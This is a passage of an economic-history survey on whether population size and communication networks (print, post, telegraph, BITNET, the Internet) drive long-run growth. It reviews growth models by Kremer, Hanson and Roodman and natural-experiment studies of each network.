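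They object that people in small societies learn mostly from their parents, not from the best practitioner, as the model assumes. When everyone copies only a parent, or only the most common method, the effect of population size disappears. They also reviewed eight studies that tested population size alongside some other cause, such as risk or mobility. Six found no effect of population. The other two, on Oceania and on food producers, did find an effect, but neither had allowed for specialisation, which is more common in larger societies and lets a few people master difficult crafts.

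In *Understanding cumulative cultural evolution* (2016), Henrich, Boyd and colleagues replied that people typically learn from their parents first and then improve by copying someone more successful. Henrich's original paper had already covered this combination. If people copy the best practitioner only a tenth of the time, skills grow or decay a tenth as fast, but the critical group size stays the same. His critics' result holds only if people never copy the best practitioner.

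The reply also objected to counting heads. The relevant population is the one that shares information, and several of the negative studies used peoples with extensive outside contacts that nobody had measured. A band of 300 that regularly meets 20 similar bands may have thousands of potential teachers. But Henrich and colleagues left the Tasmanian evidence for a separate paper, and Vaesen's side was unmoved. It called the Tasmanian effect a red herring in the title of its *Reply to Henrich et al.*

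The objection about contact is sound, but it makes the theory harder to test. Without a separate measure of contact, a defender can attribute any small group's complex toolkit to unrecorded contact with neighbours. The Oceanic study is the best of the field tests because the sea limits such contact, though it has only ten cases. Tasmania is poor evidence as long as archaeologists disagree about what its people lost. Even on Henrich's account, isolation led to a simpler but stable set of tools, so restoring contact would have raised the level of technology without permanently changing its growth rate.

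### Hanson's growth modes

*Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson, 1998), the paper behind Hanson's account of great jumps, offers an alternative to Kremer's smooth curve. It treats history as a few long periods of steady exponential growth, each far faster than the one before. Its data are estimates of total world output by the economic historian De Long (1998), with newer population figures for the period before 10,000 BC.

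Hanson first added several exponential curves together, so that a fast-growing sector can exist for centuries before it is large enough to affect the total. He also fitted, and preferred, a more flexible formula that lets each transition be sharp or gradual. In that version, farming replaced hunting fairly abruptly, while industry has been replacing farming very slowly.

| Model of world output | Average error | Doubling times |
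|---|---|---|
| One hyperbola | 10% | Shrink to zero in 2004 |
| Four exponentials added together | 1.8% | 230,000, 860, 58 and 15 years |
| Three exponentials with flexible transitions | 1.7% | 224,000 years (hunting), 909 years (farming) and 6.3 years (industry) |

The smaller errors do not settle which curve is better, because a curve with more adjustable numbers nearly always fits 54 data points more closely. Four exponentials have eight such numbers, a starting size and a growth rate for each, whereas a hyperbola has two or three. Hanson's preferred curve also overestimates later growth. It implies that world output grew about 2.7-fold between 2000 and 2019, but output only doubled in the series that Roodman used (the two series measure output somewhat differently).

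Hanson's model suggests a way to look for the cause of the industrial jump. If the new growth mode existed on a small scale before it dominated, something in the eighteenth century should already have been doubling every 6 to 15 years. Scientific journals fit this description. Their number doubled about every 15 years from 1750, growing a thousandfold over the next 150 years. In 1750, world output took about a century to double.

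Hanson proposed that the industrial era's faster growth came from a new way of spreading knowledge. In the farming era, seeds and tools passed between neighbours who were not specialists, whereas industrial-era specialists wrote to and read one another wherever they lived. A brewer in 1600 might have learned mainly from other brewers in the district, while a chemist in 1850 could learn from chemists in several countries. If Hanson is right, this change in communication permanently raised the growth rate, by more than a hundredfold in his preferred model, which is the largest effect claimed for networks in the long-run literature.

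But Hanson says that the evidence supports his proposal "only weakly", because it is a rough coincidence in dates and doubling times. Other measures of science grew at different speeds, with important discoveries doubling every 20 years and American engineers every 10, so a researcher with several series to choose from will probably find one that matches. The doubling time to be matched also depends on the model. The 15 years in his first model suggests journals, while the 6.3 years in his preferred one suggests some much broader scientific activity. Even a perfect match would not establish the direction of cause, since richer countries can afford more scientists, who then start more journals. Historians can test the effect of printed and posted knowledge more directly by comparing places that gained access to it at different times.

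Hanson also used the modes to forecast that, if the next jump resembles earlier ones, the world economy would then double every one to two weeks. He bases this forecast on only three past jumps, one of them in the size of animal brains, and does not say what would cause another.

### Smooth acceleration or separate jumps

Roodman went back to a single accelerating process but added chance. In his 2020 model for Open Philanthropy, the growth rate of world output depends on output itself, and random shocks such as plagues and wars alter its later path. An early run of luck can bring industrialisation forward by thousands of years. Roodman ran the model 10,000 times from 10,000 BC, and actual history stayed near the middle of the simulated paths. In runs starting from 2019, the median date at which output becomes infinite is 2047, give or take 16 years.

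He takes the result as a sign that self-reinforcing growth is unstable and could end in an explosion or a collapse, but he does not expect infinite output. He argues that the formula must eventually fail, partly because it spreads every innovation around the world instantly, while real innovations take time to adopt. Since the formula, like Kurzweil's model, already assumes perfect communication, its fit cannot show what better communication contributed.

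Roodman tested whether growth followed a smooth process by fitting the model only to data before each date and comparing the next figure with the model's simulations. World output in 1820 was higher than in 95% of the simulations, and the figures for 1870 and 1913 were also above the 90th percentile. The last four figures, all since 1990, were unusually low. A smooth curve with random shocks therefore underpredicts the Industrial Revolution and overpredicts recent growth.

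The researcher Ben Garfinkel argued in 2020 that the early data are too poor to establish that growth accelerated smoothly. He read Kremer's regression as showing little more than that growth is faster now than in the distant past, which a few separate jumps would explain equally well. He also cited radiocarbon evidence that farming brought distinct bursts of population growth in different regions.

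Kremer's appendix shows how uncertain the early population figures are. For 4000 BC, his main source gives 7 million people and another gives 86.5 million. In the main source, population grew about eight times as fast in the four thousand years after that date as in the six thousand years before it, which looks like acceleration. In the other, it grew about six times as fast in the four thousand years before that date as in the four thousand years after, which looks like a jump followed by a slowdown. Kremer's regression still fits both sources very well, because the high growth rates of recent centuries dominate the result. He took this as a sign that his finding is robust, but it also suggests that the regression can hardly distinguish the two histories.

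Roodman accepted that growth may have come in jumps, and pointed out that his own model had fit 1820 poorly. But he thought Garfinkel had tested too narrow a claim, because the growth rate need not rise in strict proportion to output for output to reach infinity. In Roodman's estimate, a doubling of output raises the growth rate by about 46%, and any positive figure would eventually lead to the same outcome. He also defended Kremer for checking whether the errors around his curve looked random, which people who compare curves by eye rarely do. He did not think that jumps make an explosion less likely, since Hanson's forecast is at least as extreme as his own. Roodman's reply does not resolve Garfinkel's doubts about the data. If jumps caused the past acceleration, a forecaster has to work out what would cause the next jump, and a curve fitted to past output cannot show that.

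### Contact and population in the same data

Other long-run series provide little independent evidence. According to What We Owe the Future's *How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history* (2023), Angus Maddison's widely used output figures for the period before 1500 draw heavily on the same population atlas as Kremer's. Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones, who compiled the atlas, joked that they had not often "pulled numbers out of the sky." De Long built his series on Kremer's population figures, and Hanson relied mainly on De Long. Roodman's series starts in 10,000 BC with 4 million people, each with Maddison's subsistence income of $400 a year. For most of history, these output series are therefore little more than population estimates multiplied by a nearly constant income.

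In principle, a historian could estimate communication's contribution to growth as the part that population does not explain. Suppose that growth is proportional to the number of people in contact, which is population times the share who are connected. In Kremer's main series, population was 4.2 times as large in 1750 as in the year 1, and its growth rate was 8 times as high, so the connected share would have nearly doubled. But from 1000 to 1750, population rose 2.7-fold and its growth rate only 2.4-fold, so the connected share would have fallen by 13%, even though printing arrived in Europe during that period.

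Neither figure is a credible estimate of communication's effect, because wars, epidemics and errors in the data affect the remainder at least as much. Better data would remove some of that noise but not the main difficulty, which is that population, trade, cities and writing all grew together. The flooding of the land bridges is the only event in these studies that changed contact between populations far more than their size, and it left only five regions to compare.

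## Natural experiments with print, post and journals

Earlier waves of invention had died away, and the economic historian Joel Mokyr thought the "true miracle" of the Industrial Revolution was that it did not. He attributed its persistence largely to a fall in access costs, which are the money, time and effort people spend on reaching knowledge that somebody else already has. An ironmaster who learned from a manual or a correspondent that others had solved his problem could move on to the next one. Easier access also let inventors combine known techniques in new ways, which Mokyr expected to expand knowledge "at an even faster rate". *A Penny for Your Thoughts* (Hanlon, Heblich and colleagues, 2022) quotes both remarks in its study of cheap postage, which is probably the most direct test of the idea.

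The growth models represent a fall in access costs as a rise in the access share κ. Mokyr's thesis is that lower access costs led to more invention, and that they kept growth from sinking back afterwards. Most of the evidence concerns the first claim. It comes from occasions when access costs fell for some people and not for others, or when a war or a foreign language cut people off from knowledge.

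### The printing press

Johannes Gutenberg set up the first European press with movable type in Mainz around 1450, and by 1500 the price of books had fallen by two thirds. Dittmar (2011), in *Information Technology and Economic Change*, compared cities that had presses by 1500 with similar cities that did not. Over the next century, the cities with presses grew 60% faster. If a city without a press grew by 30%, a similar one with a press would grow by about 48%.

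Dittmar considered whether printers had chosen cities that were about to prosper, and found that the early adopters had no growth advantage before printing arrived. He also used a city's distance from Mainz as an instrumental variable, meaning that it influenced whether the city got a press but should not have affected its growth in any other way. Only a few men in Mainz knew the secrets of the technology at first, and as printers moved outward, nearby cities tended to get presses sooner.

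To illustrate the calculation, suppose that 60% of the cities near Mainz had a press by 1500 but only 20% of the distant ones did, and that the near cities then grew by 30% and the distant ones by 22%. If distance affected growth only through printing, the 40-point gap in presses caused the 8-point gap in growth, so having a press raised a city's growth by 8/0.4, or 20 percentage points.

Distance from Mainz did not predict city growth before printing, which supports the assumption. This does not rule out a new influence that favoured the same region after 1500, such as the Reformation, although printing helped spread the Reformation.

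A larger difficulty is that early modern cities grew by attracting migrants, since more people died in them than were born there. Dittmar treats this growth as a sign of prosperity, because people moved to places with better wages and opportunities. But migration between towns did not increase Europe's population, and it may have added little to its knowledge.

Print also spread commercial knowledge more than technical knowledge. Printers produced hundreds of textbooks and manuals that taught merchants to convert currencies, calculate interest and keep double-entry accounts. Most of the growth advantage went to ports, where merchants could use these skills in long-distance trade. Dittmar thinks print probably did less to spread industrial techniques, which still travelled mainly with skilled workers. Even the method of casting type stayed half secret for nearly a century, until Vannoccio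 Biringuccio published a description in 1540.

The benefits stayed local because books were heavy, fragile and expensive to move. Sending 21 of them from Lyon to Medina del Campo in Spain cost as much as a skilled craftsman earned in 30 days. Printing therefore reduced the cost of getting books much more for people who lived near a press than for everyone else, which makes the comparison between cities possible. It also means that sixteenth-century print was a weaker network than the falling price of books suggests.

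*How the Medium Shapes the Message* (2019), by Cristian Jara-Figueroa, Amy Yu and César Hidalgo, uses the same instrument to study an outcome closer to invention. Using nearly 50,000 biographies of famous people, the researchers found that cities which adopted printing earlier were more likely to become the birthplace of a famous scientist or artist in the following years. This could be because children who grew up among books made more discoveries. It could also be because printing preserved the names of people whom an earlier age would have forgotten, and the researchers themselves present their results as evidence that communication technologies shape the historical record. Their data do not show how much of the increase was in achievement and how much was in fame.

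Gregory Clark, another economic historian, looked in 2001 for an effect of printing on the productivity of the whole economy and found none. According to Dittmar, Clark attributed this to the very small size of the printing industry and buyers' weak response to lower prices. For example, if people spent a thousandth of their income on books, a two-thirds fall in the price would have saved them less than 0.1% of their income.

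Dittmar objects that this leaves out benefits beyond the book trade, such as the profits of a merchant who learned accounting from a manual. He adds that until the mid-1990s economists could not find productivity gains from computers either. His objection answers the arithmetic better than it explains the missing productivity growth. A merchant's extra profits are part of national output, so large benefits should have appeared in the aggregate figures. A modest gain could be lost in such rough figures, but a Europe-wide gain as large as the difference between cities would be hard to miss.

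Mokyr, too, thought that printing's aggregate effects were small, although he counted the press among the most important inventions for reducing access costs. Both can be true if cheap books made little difference to production without other conditions, such as widespread literacy and people looking for useful knowledge. In that case printing was one of Hanson's enabling factors. It arrived three centuries before the Industrial Revolution, so it can hardly have triggered it.

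### Britain's Penny Post

By the 1830s British scientists and engineers used the post heavily, and letters had few substitutes over long distances. The physicist Michael Faraday's surviving correspondence runs to more than 4,900 letters. Postage was expensive because the government used it to raise revenue. The charge for a single sheet rose in steps with distance, from 4 pence for up to 15 miles to 9 pence for 80 to 120 miles, and more beyond that. Each extra sheet added to the charge.

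On 10 January 1840, after a campaign led by Rowland Hill, the Post Office began carrying any letter of up to half an ounce between any two places in the United Kingdom for one penny. The price of sending a three-sheet letter from London to Edinburgh fell from 39½ pence, between a tenth and a fifth of a professor's daily pay, to 2 pence. The number of letters sent in Great Britain doubled within a year, from 73 million to 151 million, and reached 312 million by 1850.

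John Henslow, a botanist and friend of Charles Darwin, sent out 100 copies of printed instructions so that farmers in Suffolk could all try the same agricultural experiment. He said he could never have kept up the resulting correspondence without the penny post.

The reform is an unusually good natural experiment for economists because it cut the price of letters most between distant towns and, unlike the waterways Romer cited, did not change the cost of moving people or goods. Hanlon and colleagues reconstructed the network of post roads and 618 post offices to work out what a letter between each pair of towns had cost before 1840. They then studied the reform's effect on scientific citations and patents.

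The citations come from the *Philosophical Transactions of the Royal Society*, the leading British scientific journal. Authors at the time cited other scientists by printing their surnames in capital letters, without naming particular papers, so the researchers had to identify each person and find out where he lived. From 389 articles published between 1830 and 1849, they traced 1,251 citations to living scientists in Great Britain.

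Before the reform, scientists cited each other less if letters between them were expensive. Doubling the postage between two towns went with an estimated 56% fewer citations. After the reform, when everyone paid a penny, pairs of towns whose postage had been twice as high still had 22% fewer citations. The researchers conclude that the reform removed about 70% of the fall in citations associated with postage cost, and suggest that the rest came from other effects of distance.

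The comparison allows each town's total citations, both made and received, to change between the two decades. If Cambridge had more active scientists in the 1840s, for instance, its citations to both near and distant towns would have risen, and the method would not attribute that increase to the post. Another version also allows for any permanent tie between two towns, and the effect is at least as large. That version uses only a few hundred observations because most pairs of towns never had a citation between them.

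Because the method sets aside changes in each town's total, the result shows that scientists redirected their citations toward colleagues who had become cheaper to write to, but not that they made more discoveries. The researchers considered testing whether towns with better access produced more articles, but the journal published too few for a reliable answer.

Patents come closer to measuring invention. There were 7,172 of them in England and Wales over the two decades, but patents of the period contain no citations, so the researchers could not trace links between inventors. They calculated instead how much the reform improved each town's opportunities to correspond with the rest of the country:

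letter access of town n = sum over all other towns i of A_i / (d^γ · c^η)

A_i is how attractive town i is as a place to write to, based mainly on its population. The variable d is the cost of travelling between the towns, and c is the postage. The exponents γ and η measure how strongly each cost discourages letters.

The researchers estimated η from a count of letters sent to London during one week of January 1838. They compared towns just short of a distance at which the postage jumped with towns just beyond it, and concluded that 1% higher postage meant about 1.5% fewer letters. With η at 1.5, cutting the price to a penny increased access 27-fold (9^1.5) for a town whose letters had all cost 9 pence, but only 8-fold (4^1.5) for a town whose letters had cost 4 pence.

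Finally, Hanlon and colleagues used a difference-in-differences analysis to compare towns with larger and smaller gains in letter access, allowing for population, distance from London, the spread of the railways and differing trends across counties. A town whose access improved by one standard deviation more than another's (roughly the gap between an average town and one with a larger gain than five sixths of the others) had between 0.075 and 0.114 more patents over the decade. The researchers equate this with 2.2% to 3.3% of the average number before the reform.

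These percentages may be too low. The estimates come from a Poisson-type regression, in which a coefficient of 0.114 usually means about 12% more patents, not 0.114 more patents. Read this way, the results imply gains of 8% to 12%.

The statistical evidence is weak on either interpretation. Both estimates are significant only at the 10% level, meaning that chance would produce a result this strong up to one time in ten even if the reform had no effect. The simplest comparison, which doesn't adjust for population and transport, shows no clear effect. When the researchers included country districts without a post town, the estimate more than tripled and became significant at the 1% level. All the versions point in the same direction, but the size of the effect depends heavily on how one measures access.

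The patent results exclude London because it produced far more patents than any other place and because the researchers expected cheap letters to matter less there. This is reasonable for comparing provincial towns, but it removes the largest centre of invention from the only part of the study that measures invention. The 2022 figures are also the latest. RePEc's *Stephan Heblich*, which lists the publications of one of the four economists, gives no newer version.

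### Post offices in the United States

In 2016 Daron Acemoglu, Jacob Moscona and James Robinson reported that American places with post offices in the nineteenth century tended to have more patenting in later years. They used post offices as a sign of state capacity, the government's ability to reach and serve its citizens, and not as a measure of communication. History News Network summarized the study under the title *How the Rise of the Post Office Explains American Innovation*, which greatly overstates the finding. A growing town was likely to get both a post office and more inventors. Hanlon and colleagues also point out that the study does not separate the effect of cheaper communication from the effects of other things a capable government provides.

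Another complication, mentioned in the Postal Service's own summary, *Post Offices spurred innovation, researchers write* (2016), is that post offices made it easier to file a patent as well as exposing people to more information. An inventor in a remote county who could apply by mail might patent a device that he would otherwise have built and used without a patent.

A later reform, the Pendleton Act of 1883, offers a better comparison. Before the act, American politicians handed out postal jobs to their supporters, and clerks often lost them when a rival faction took over. The act required examinations for new staff and protected employees from political dismissal. It applied first to 23 large post offices, and in 1893 the government extended it to more than 500 others. Aneja and Xu (2024) found in *Strengthening State Capacity* that the reform reduced delivery errors and made post offices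 more productive.

In a 2022 draft, Aneja and Xu also examined patents. Reformed cities produced roughly 8% to 10% more of them than comparable unreformed cities, and the increase took some years to build up. They then looked at patents registered jointly by people or firms in two different cities. In a given year, about 6% of the city pairs in their sample had such a patent. When both cities had a reformed post office, the chance rose by about 3 percentage points. (The abstract of the published article does not mention patents.)

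The result for pairs is harder to explain by local prosperity than the result for single cities, because it depends on a connection between two places. But it may reflect trade in patents more than shared research. The reform increased the share of patents that an inventor registered together with a business, but not the share with several inventors. Reliable mail helps an inventor in a small city find a manufacturer elsewhere and agree on terms, which makes inventing more profitable even if the two never exchange a technical idea.

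The reform did more than speed up letters, since the reformed offices also took on about 14% more staff. The post has also always carried orders, payments and newspapers. *Infrastructure and Development*, which follows the spread of post offices across American counties from 1845 to 1896, lists cheaper transactions, stronger social ties and the diffusion of ideas as ways the mail could raise incomes. In *Communication and Manufacturing*, Feigenbaum and Rotemberg studied the later introduction of mail delivery to rural homes, before which there was an average of one post office per 100 square miles. Home delivery changed what local manufacturers produced, but the study does not cover innovation. Some of the same doubt applies to the Penny Post, because its letters could carry orders for machine parts as well as sketches of machines.

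### Scientists cut off by war

If access to journals matters, losing it should harm scientific work. The First World War divided the world's scientists into two camps that could no longer easily read each other's journals, and after the war the Allied side boycotted German and Austrian scientists well into the 1920s. Alessandro Iaria, Carlo Schwarz and Fabian Waldinger studied the consequences in *Frontier Knowledge and Scientific Production* (2018).

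War disrupts science in many ways, so a fall in output after 1914 would be weak evidence that losing access to foreign research was the cause. The three economists compared scientists who had relied on leading research from abroad with scientists who had relied on leading research from home. Both groups lived through the war, but the first lost access to more of the research it needed. That group then published fewer papers in top journals, produced less work that earned Nobel nominations, and introduced fewer new scientific terms, including fewer that later appeared in patents.

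The effect depended heavily on the quality of the lost research. The output of scientists who had depended on the top 1% of papers fell twice as much as that of scientists who had depended on the top 3%. For a typical researcher, κ as a simple fraction of all existing knowledge may be a poor guide, because losing a few outstanding papers can be worse than losing hundreds of ordinary ones. This also fits the idea-flow models, in which growth depends on contact with the most productive people.

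Two of these measures are partly relative. Top journals have limited space and the Nobel committees receive a limited number of nominations, so the other group may have gained some of what one group lost. The count of new terms that appear in later patents is less affected, because it has no fixed total. The patent evidence is therefore the best reason to think that the break reduced discovery and did not just shift credit for it.

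A temporary break could also help distinguish the growth models, if researchers could follow its effects for long enough. Suppose that isolation halves research efficiency for twelve years in an economy whose technology would otherwise grow at 1% a year. In Romer's model, technology ends up about 6% lower and stays there. In Jones's, with 1−φ at 3, it is about 5% lower when the break ends, but researchers can still find the ideas they missed, and the gap shrinks to about 1% over the next fifty years. Nobody has observed this directly, and another world war began well before fifty years had passed.

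### Technical books in Japanese

In *Codification, Technology Absorption, and the Globalization of the Industrial Revolution*, a 2024 working paper, Réka Juhász, Shogo Sakabe and David Weinstein asked whether countries in the late nineteenth century needed technical knowledge in their own language before they could adopt the new industrial methods. Codification here means putting know-how into writing.

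"Codification, Technology Absorption, and the Globalization of the Industrial Revolution" examines which industries stood to benefit most from the techniques described in patents. Those industries gained ground on others only in countries and colonies whose people had access to written technical knowledge. Japan's new government sponsored translation on an enormous scale after 1868, and the same pattern appeared there only once Japanese readers had about as much technical literature as German readers had in 1870.

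The timing is suggestive because British engineers had published much of the knowledge decades earlier and foreign trade had reopened in the 1850s, so neither the ideas nor contact with foreigners had been enough. But the government was also building engineering schools and hiring foreign experts. A general improvement in the economy would have helped every industry, whereas engineers would have helped most in exactly the industries that used patented techniques. The translations and the engineers probably depended on each other, because teachers make manuals easier to follow and can reach more students with them.

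This catch-up was a level effect in one country. Any lasting contribution to world growth would have come later, from Japanese engineers who began to make their own discoveries. In the idea production function, these engineers increase R, the number of researchers, rather than κ for the researchers already at work. Communication that brings new people within reach of the frontier may therefore matter more in the long run than better communication among people already there.

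### Relative gains and national gains

Nearly all these studies compare places, people or industries that gained more access with others that gained less. Clancy (2022), in *July 2022 updates*, concludes from the Penny Post that cheaper communication disproportionately helps places far from the centres of invention. This conclusion is about relative gains and is compatible with very different effects on the country as a whole.

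Suppose remote towns and near towns would each have produced 100 patents without cheap post. A difference-in-differences study would find the same effect, 10 patents, in every row below.

| What cheap post does | Remote towns | Near towns | Measured effect | National change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inventors move from near towns to remote ones | 105 | 95 | 10 | 0 |
| Only remote towns invent more | 110 | 100 | 10 | +10 |
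| All towns invent more, remote ones most | 130 | 120 | 10 | +50 |
| Near towns invent less, perhaps from overload | 100 | 90 | 10 | −10 |

Relocation is the main worry about the printing evidence, since the city growth that Dittmar measured came from migrants. It matters less for the Penny Post, because Hanlon and colleagues controlled for changes in each town's population. But inventors are so few that some could have moved without affecting the population figures, and if they left London, the study would have recorded the gain in the provinces but not London's loss.

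The third row may be just as important. In the simplest version of the British patent comparison, inventors in a town with an average improvement in letter access took out about 80% more patents in the 1840s than in the 1830s. The method attributes none of this shared rise to the post. Attributing all of it to the post would also be wrong, because railways were spreading and the courts had begun to favour patent holders. But inventors everywhere could write more cheaply to at least some correspondents. The true national effect could be several times the measured one or close to zero.

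Even a reliable national figure would not settle whether cheap post raised growth permanently. If it raised research efficiency by 10%, Romer's model predicts that a growth rate of 2% would rise permanently to 2.2%. Jones's model, with 1−φ at 3, predicts that technology would end up only about 3% more advanced than it would otherwise have been. The British data cover only one decade after the reform, and over that period the two predictions are almost the same.

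Following the towns for a century would not settle the question either. If inventors in remote towns began to improve machinery faster, engineers near the capital would soon learn of the improvements through the same cheap post and adopt them. The gap between the two groups would stop widening even if the whole country were progressing faster than before. The better a network spreads ideas, the sooner its effect on growth disappears from a comparison between the places it connects. To detect that effect, researchers would need groups that stayed cut off from each other for generations, as Kremer's islands did.

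## Natural experiments with electronic networks

A penny letter travelled no faster than the train or ship that carried it. The telegraph removed this limit for short messages, and the computer networks of the 1980s removed it for long documents and data files. Economists have studied both with much the same methods they used to study the post, and they face the same difficulty that a gain for some relative to others need not be a gain for the whole country.

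### What the telegraph could carry

On 28 July 1866, after almost ten years and four failed attempts, a telegraph cable began to carry messages reliably between Britain and the United States. Nobody could have predicted the date, because it depended on the weather and on whether the cable broke. Steinwender (2018), in *Real Effects of Information Frictions*, used this unpredictable timing to study cotton, the most important transatlantic trade. Merchants bought cotton in New York and sold it to British mills at Liverpool, so they had to guess what the mills would pay when the ship arrived.

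After the cable, the average age of the latest Liverpool price known in New York fell from ten working days to 1.3 days. The average gap between the two cities' prices fell by 35%, and the variance of the gap fell by 93%. Average exports from New York to Liverpool rose from about 460 bales a day to 630.

The American Civil War had ended only three months before the data begin, so recovery from the war might have produced some of the same changes. Steinwender therefore also looked at accidental delays in communication, which were unrelated to the war. Before the cable, the price gap varied more when bad weather held up the mail ships. Once the cable was in use, prices drifted apart again when it broke down for a few days.

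She estimates the gain at 8% of the annual value of American cotton exports. About three quarters of it came from better timing, since more cotton arrived in the weeks when the mills most wanted it. If cotton exports had been 5% of national income, the gain would have been 0.4% of that income. This is a level effect with little room to grow. Once merchants had yesterday's price, even instant news could save them only about one more day, and the cotton still had to cross the ocean by ship.

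Cotton prices were also well suited to the telegraph. Both exchanges graded cotton by the same scheme, so a merchant could learn nearly everything he needed from the words "middling American" and a number. In *Spinning the Web* (2018), Réka Juhász and Steinwender studied goods that were harder to describe, following the cotton textile industry as the telegraph spread around the world. Connection to the telegraph increased trade in yarn and plain cloth more than trade in finished cloth. A buyer could order yarn by its thickness, but wanted to see a sample of a printed pattern before paying for it.

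Technical knowledge divides in a similar way. A mill owner in India could telegraph to order a spinning machine, ask the price of a spare part or report which part had broken, but a mechanic could not learn from a telegram how a well-adjusted machine sounds. Juhász and Steinwender found that the telegraph helped textile technology spread, partly through imports of machinery, which came with much of the knowledge built in. Easier adoption of British machines raised productivity in the countries that bought them, but we can infer little from this about whether anyone invented better machines. Neither study measured invention, so the telegraph's effect on the frontier of technology is still largely guesswork.

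### BITNET and research partnerships

BITNET gives more direct evidence on research. This early computer network for universities began in May 1981 with a link between the City University of New York and Yale. Its users could send e-mail, exchange data files and join mailing lists on almost 3,000 subjects. By 1990, 365 American universities had joined. The World Wide Web did not exist yet, so people used BITNET mainly to communicate and share files, not to search the literature.

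*Restructuring Research* (Agrawal and Goldfarb, 2006) examines papers by 270 American universities in seven leading electrical engineering journals from 1981 to 1991. It compares every possible pair of universities before and after both had joined Bitnet, an early academic computer network. The probability that a pair published a paper together rose by about 40% after both had joined. It didn't change when only one had joined, as one would expect if the network was responsible, since e-mail requires both universities to be connected. Collaboration didn't rise in the years before a pair was connected. It began to increase a year afterward and rose substantially in the second and third years.

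The estimated 40% increase is from a very small base, because most pairs of universities never published together in these journals. It amounts to one additional collaborating pair a year for every 1,500 connected pairs.

Agrawal and Goldfarb then divided the universities into three tiers of 90 by their earlier funding from the National Science Foundation. For pairs with one top-tier and one middle-tier member, connection raised the probability of collaboration by 133%. Pairs of two top-tier universities showed no clear gain, although they had the most research to collaborate on. The mixed pairs probably gained by dividing the work, since a well-funded laboratory could run an experiment on its expensive equipment and send the data to a colleague elsewhere for analysis.

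The gain from e-mail was several times larger for top–middle pairs in the same area, such as the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and Northeastern University in Boston, than for pairs far apart. Agrawal and Goldfarb infer that e-mail works best alongside meetings. Two engineers who have lunch together once a month can think of a project and use the network to carry it out, while two who have never met are less likely to start one.

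Universities chose when to join the network, and a university that was improving for other reasons might have joined early. The researchers could find no source of chance variation in the joining dates comparable to the weather in the Atlantic. Government funding was also shifting toward middle-tier universities over these decades, but it shifted gradually, while collaboration increased soon after each pair of universities was connected. Funding is therefore unlikely to explain the whole effect.

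### More discovery or wider participation

These results show a change in who took part in research, but they don't establish that engineers discovered more. Middle-tier universities published more after joining, while the other tiers did not. The seven journals published roughly the same number of papers throughout the period, so an additional paper from one university usually displaced a paper from another. Agrawal and Goldfarb say that their data cannot reveal an overall gain in productivity.

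In *The Impact of Information Technology on Scientists' Productivity, Quality and Collaboration Patterns*, Ding, Levin and colleagues (2009) followed 3,771 life scientists through their careers and counted all their papers, which avoided the problem of a fixed set of journals. A BITNET connection at work made no clear difference to how many papers the average scientist published or to the standing of the journals, though some groups did gain.

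| Scientists | Papers per year after BITNET | Average standing of journals |
|---|---|---|
| All | No clear change | No clear change |
| Women | 13% more | No greater gain than men |
| At the top 25 universities | No clear change | 11% higher |
| At universities ranked 26–50 | 17% more | No clear change |
| At universities below the top 50 | 6% more | No clear change |

Women also gained 14% more new co-authors than men did. Ding and colleagues think this is because women were less free to move or travel for work, so a substitute for travel helped them more. Scientists at less prestigious universities had fewer colleagues on site and benefited for a similar reason.

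BITNET's average effect on scientists' output is less certain than the differences between groups. Ding, Levin and colleagues (2010) published the study as *The Impact of Information Technology on Academic Scientists' Productivity and Collaboration Patterns*, using a smaller sample of 3,114 scientists. They found a positive overall effect that was absent from the earlier version. Because the effect appeared when the sample changed, it is probably small. In both versions, women and scientists outside the elite universities gained most.

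"Middle-ranked" also means different things in the two projects. The universities ranked 26 to 50, where Ding and colleagues found the largest gain, would mostly belong to the top tier of 90 in the engineering study. In both projects, the very best universities were not the main beneficiaries, but the results differ on how far down the rankings the gains went.

A more serious problem is that papers per scientist can rise even if the total number of papers does not. Suppose two biologists each write one paper a year alone. If e-mail leads them to write both papers together, each is credited with two papers, but the total is still two. BITNET increased the number of new co-authors in the same groups that published more, so some of the 17% may be the same research counted twice. Dividing credit for each paper among its authors would remove this effect.

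Patents are better evidence here because page limits don't constrain their number. *ICT, Collaboration, and Innovation* (Wernsdorf, Nagler and Watzinger, 2022) compared patenting by universities that had just joined BITNET with patenting by universities that would join later. In the year of connection and the next four years, inventors around a newly connected university produced an additional 0.3 university patents a year per 100,000 inhabitants, or about one more patent every three years in a college town of 100,000. The gain came entirely from universities outside large cities, and mostly from teams whose members had not patented together before.

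Several findings suggest that scientific communication was responsible. The additional patents drew closely on scientific papers, and connected universities started building more on each other's earlier patents. Firms' inventors in the same areas, who had no access to BITNET, did not patent more, so a local boom is an unlikely explanation. According to an earlier version, *ICT, Collaboration, and Science-Based Innovation* (2020), the gain came from fields whose knowledge is easy to put into writing. This fits both the telegraph evidence and Juhász and colleagues' research on the importance of written manuals in Japan.

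BITNET probably did lead to more invention, at least of the kind that universities patent. But the additional inventions seem to have been less important than the existing ones. The average university patent received fewer citations after connection, even though the total number of citations rose. Patents also became longer and more similar to earlier patents. The new patents did contain new vocabulary, but this might reflect either originality or the spread of existing knowledge, because Wernsdorf and colleagues count a word as new if it is new to American patents or just new to the region. For example, a term that reached Iowa ten years after California would count as new.

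If each further gain in communication yields less important inventions, patent counts overstate how much communication contributes to progress. In a made-up example, a university produces 10 patents a year with an average value of 10, and a new network adds 3 more with an average value of 4. The number of patents rises by 30%, but their total value rises by only 12%, and their average value falls from 10 to 8.6.

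### Firms and a missing search engine

Companies mostly connected to the Internet in the 1990s. *From Wires to Partners* (2012), by Chris Forman and Nicolas van Zeebroeck, uses American patents from 1992 to 1998 to study the effect on industrial research. When a firm's sites adopted basic Internet access, inventors at different sites became more likely to patent together. Collaboration within a single site did not increase, and neither did patenting by inventors working alone. If the Internet had made each inventor more productive by giving access to more knowledge, patenting by lone inventors should have increased too.

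Wernsdorf and colleagues found more patents, while Forman and van Zeebroeck found no rise in inventors' productivity. Wernsdorf and colleagues suggest that the results differ because BITNET brought a larger fall in communication costs. This is plausible, because a large company in 1995 already had telephones, fax machines and often a private computer network, and its researchers worked for the same employer, whereas university scientists in 1983 were trying to reach strangers at other institutions. Firms may also have already organised their research so that people who needed to talk sat in the same building.

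All these networks helped people exchange messages. A search engine helps them find knowledge when they don't know who has it. In *Shadow of the Great Firewall* (2020), Yanfeng Zheng and Qinyu Wang used Google's 2010 withdrawal from mainland China to study the effects of losing one. After Google left, inventors in mainland China drew on knowledge closer to their own fields than inventors in nearby places that kept access to Google did. Their inventions also became less valuable by comparison.

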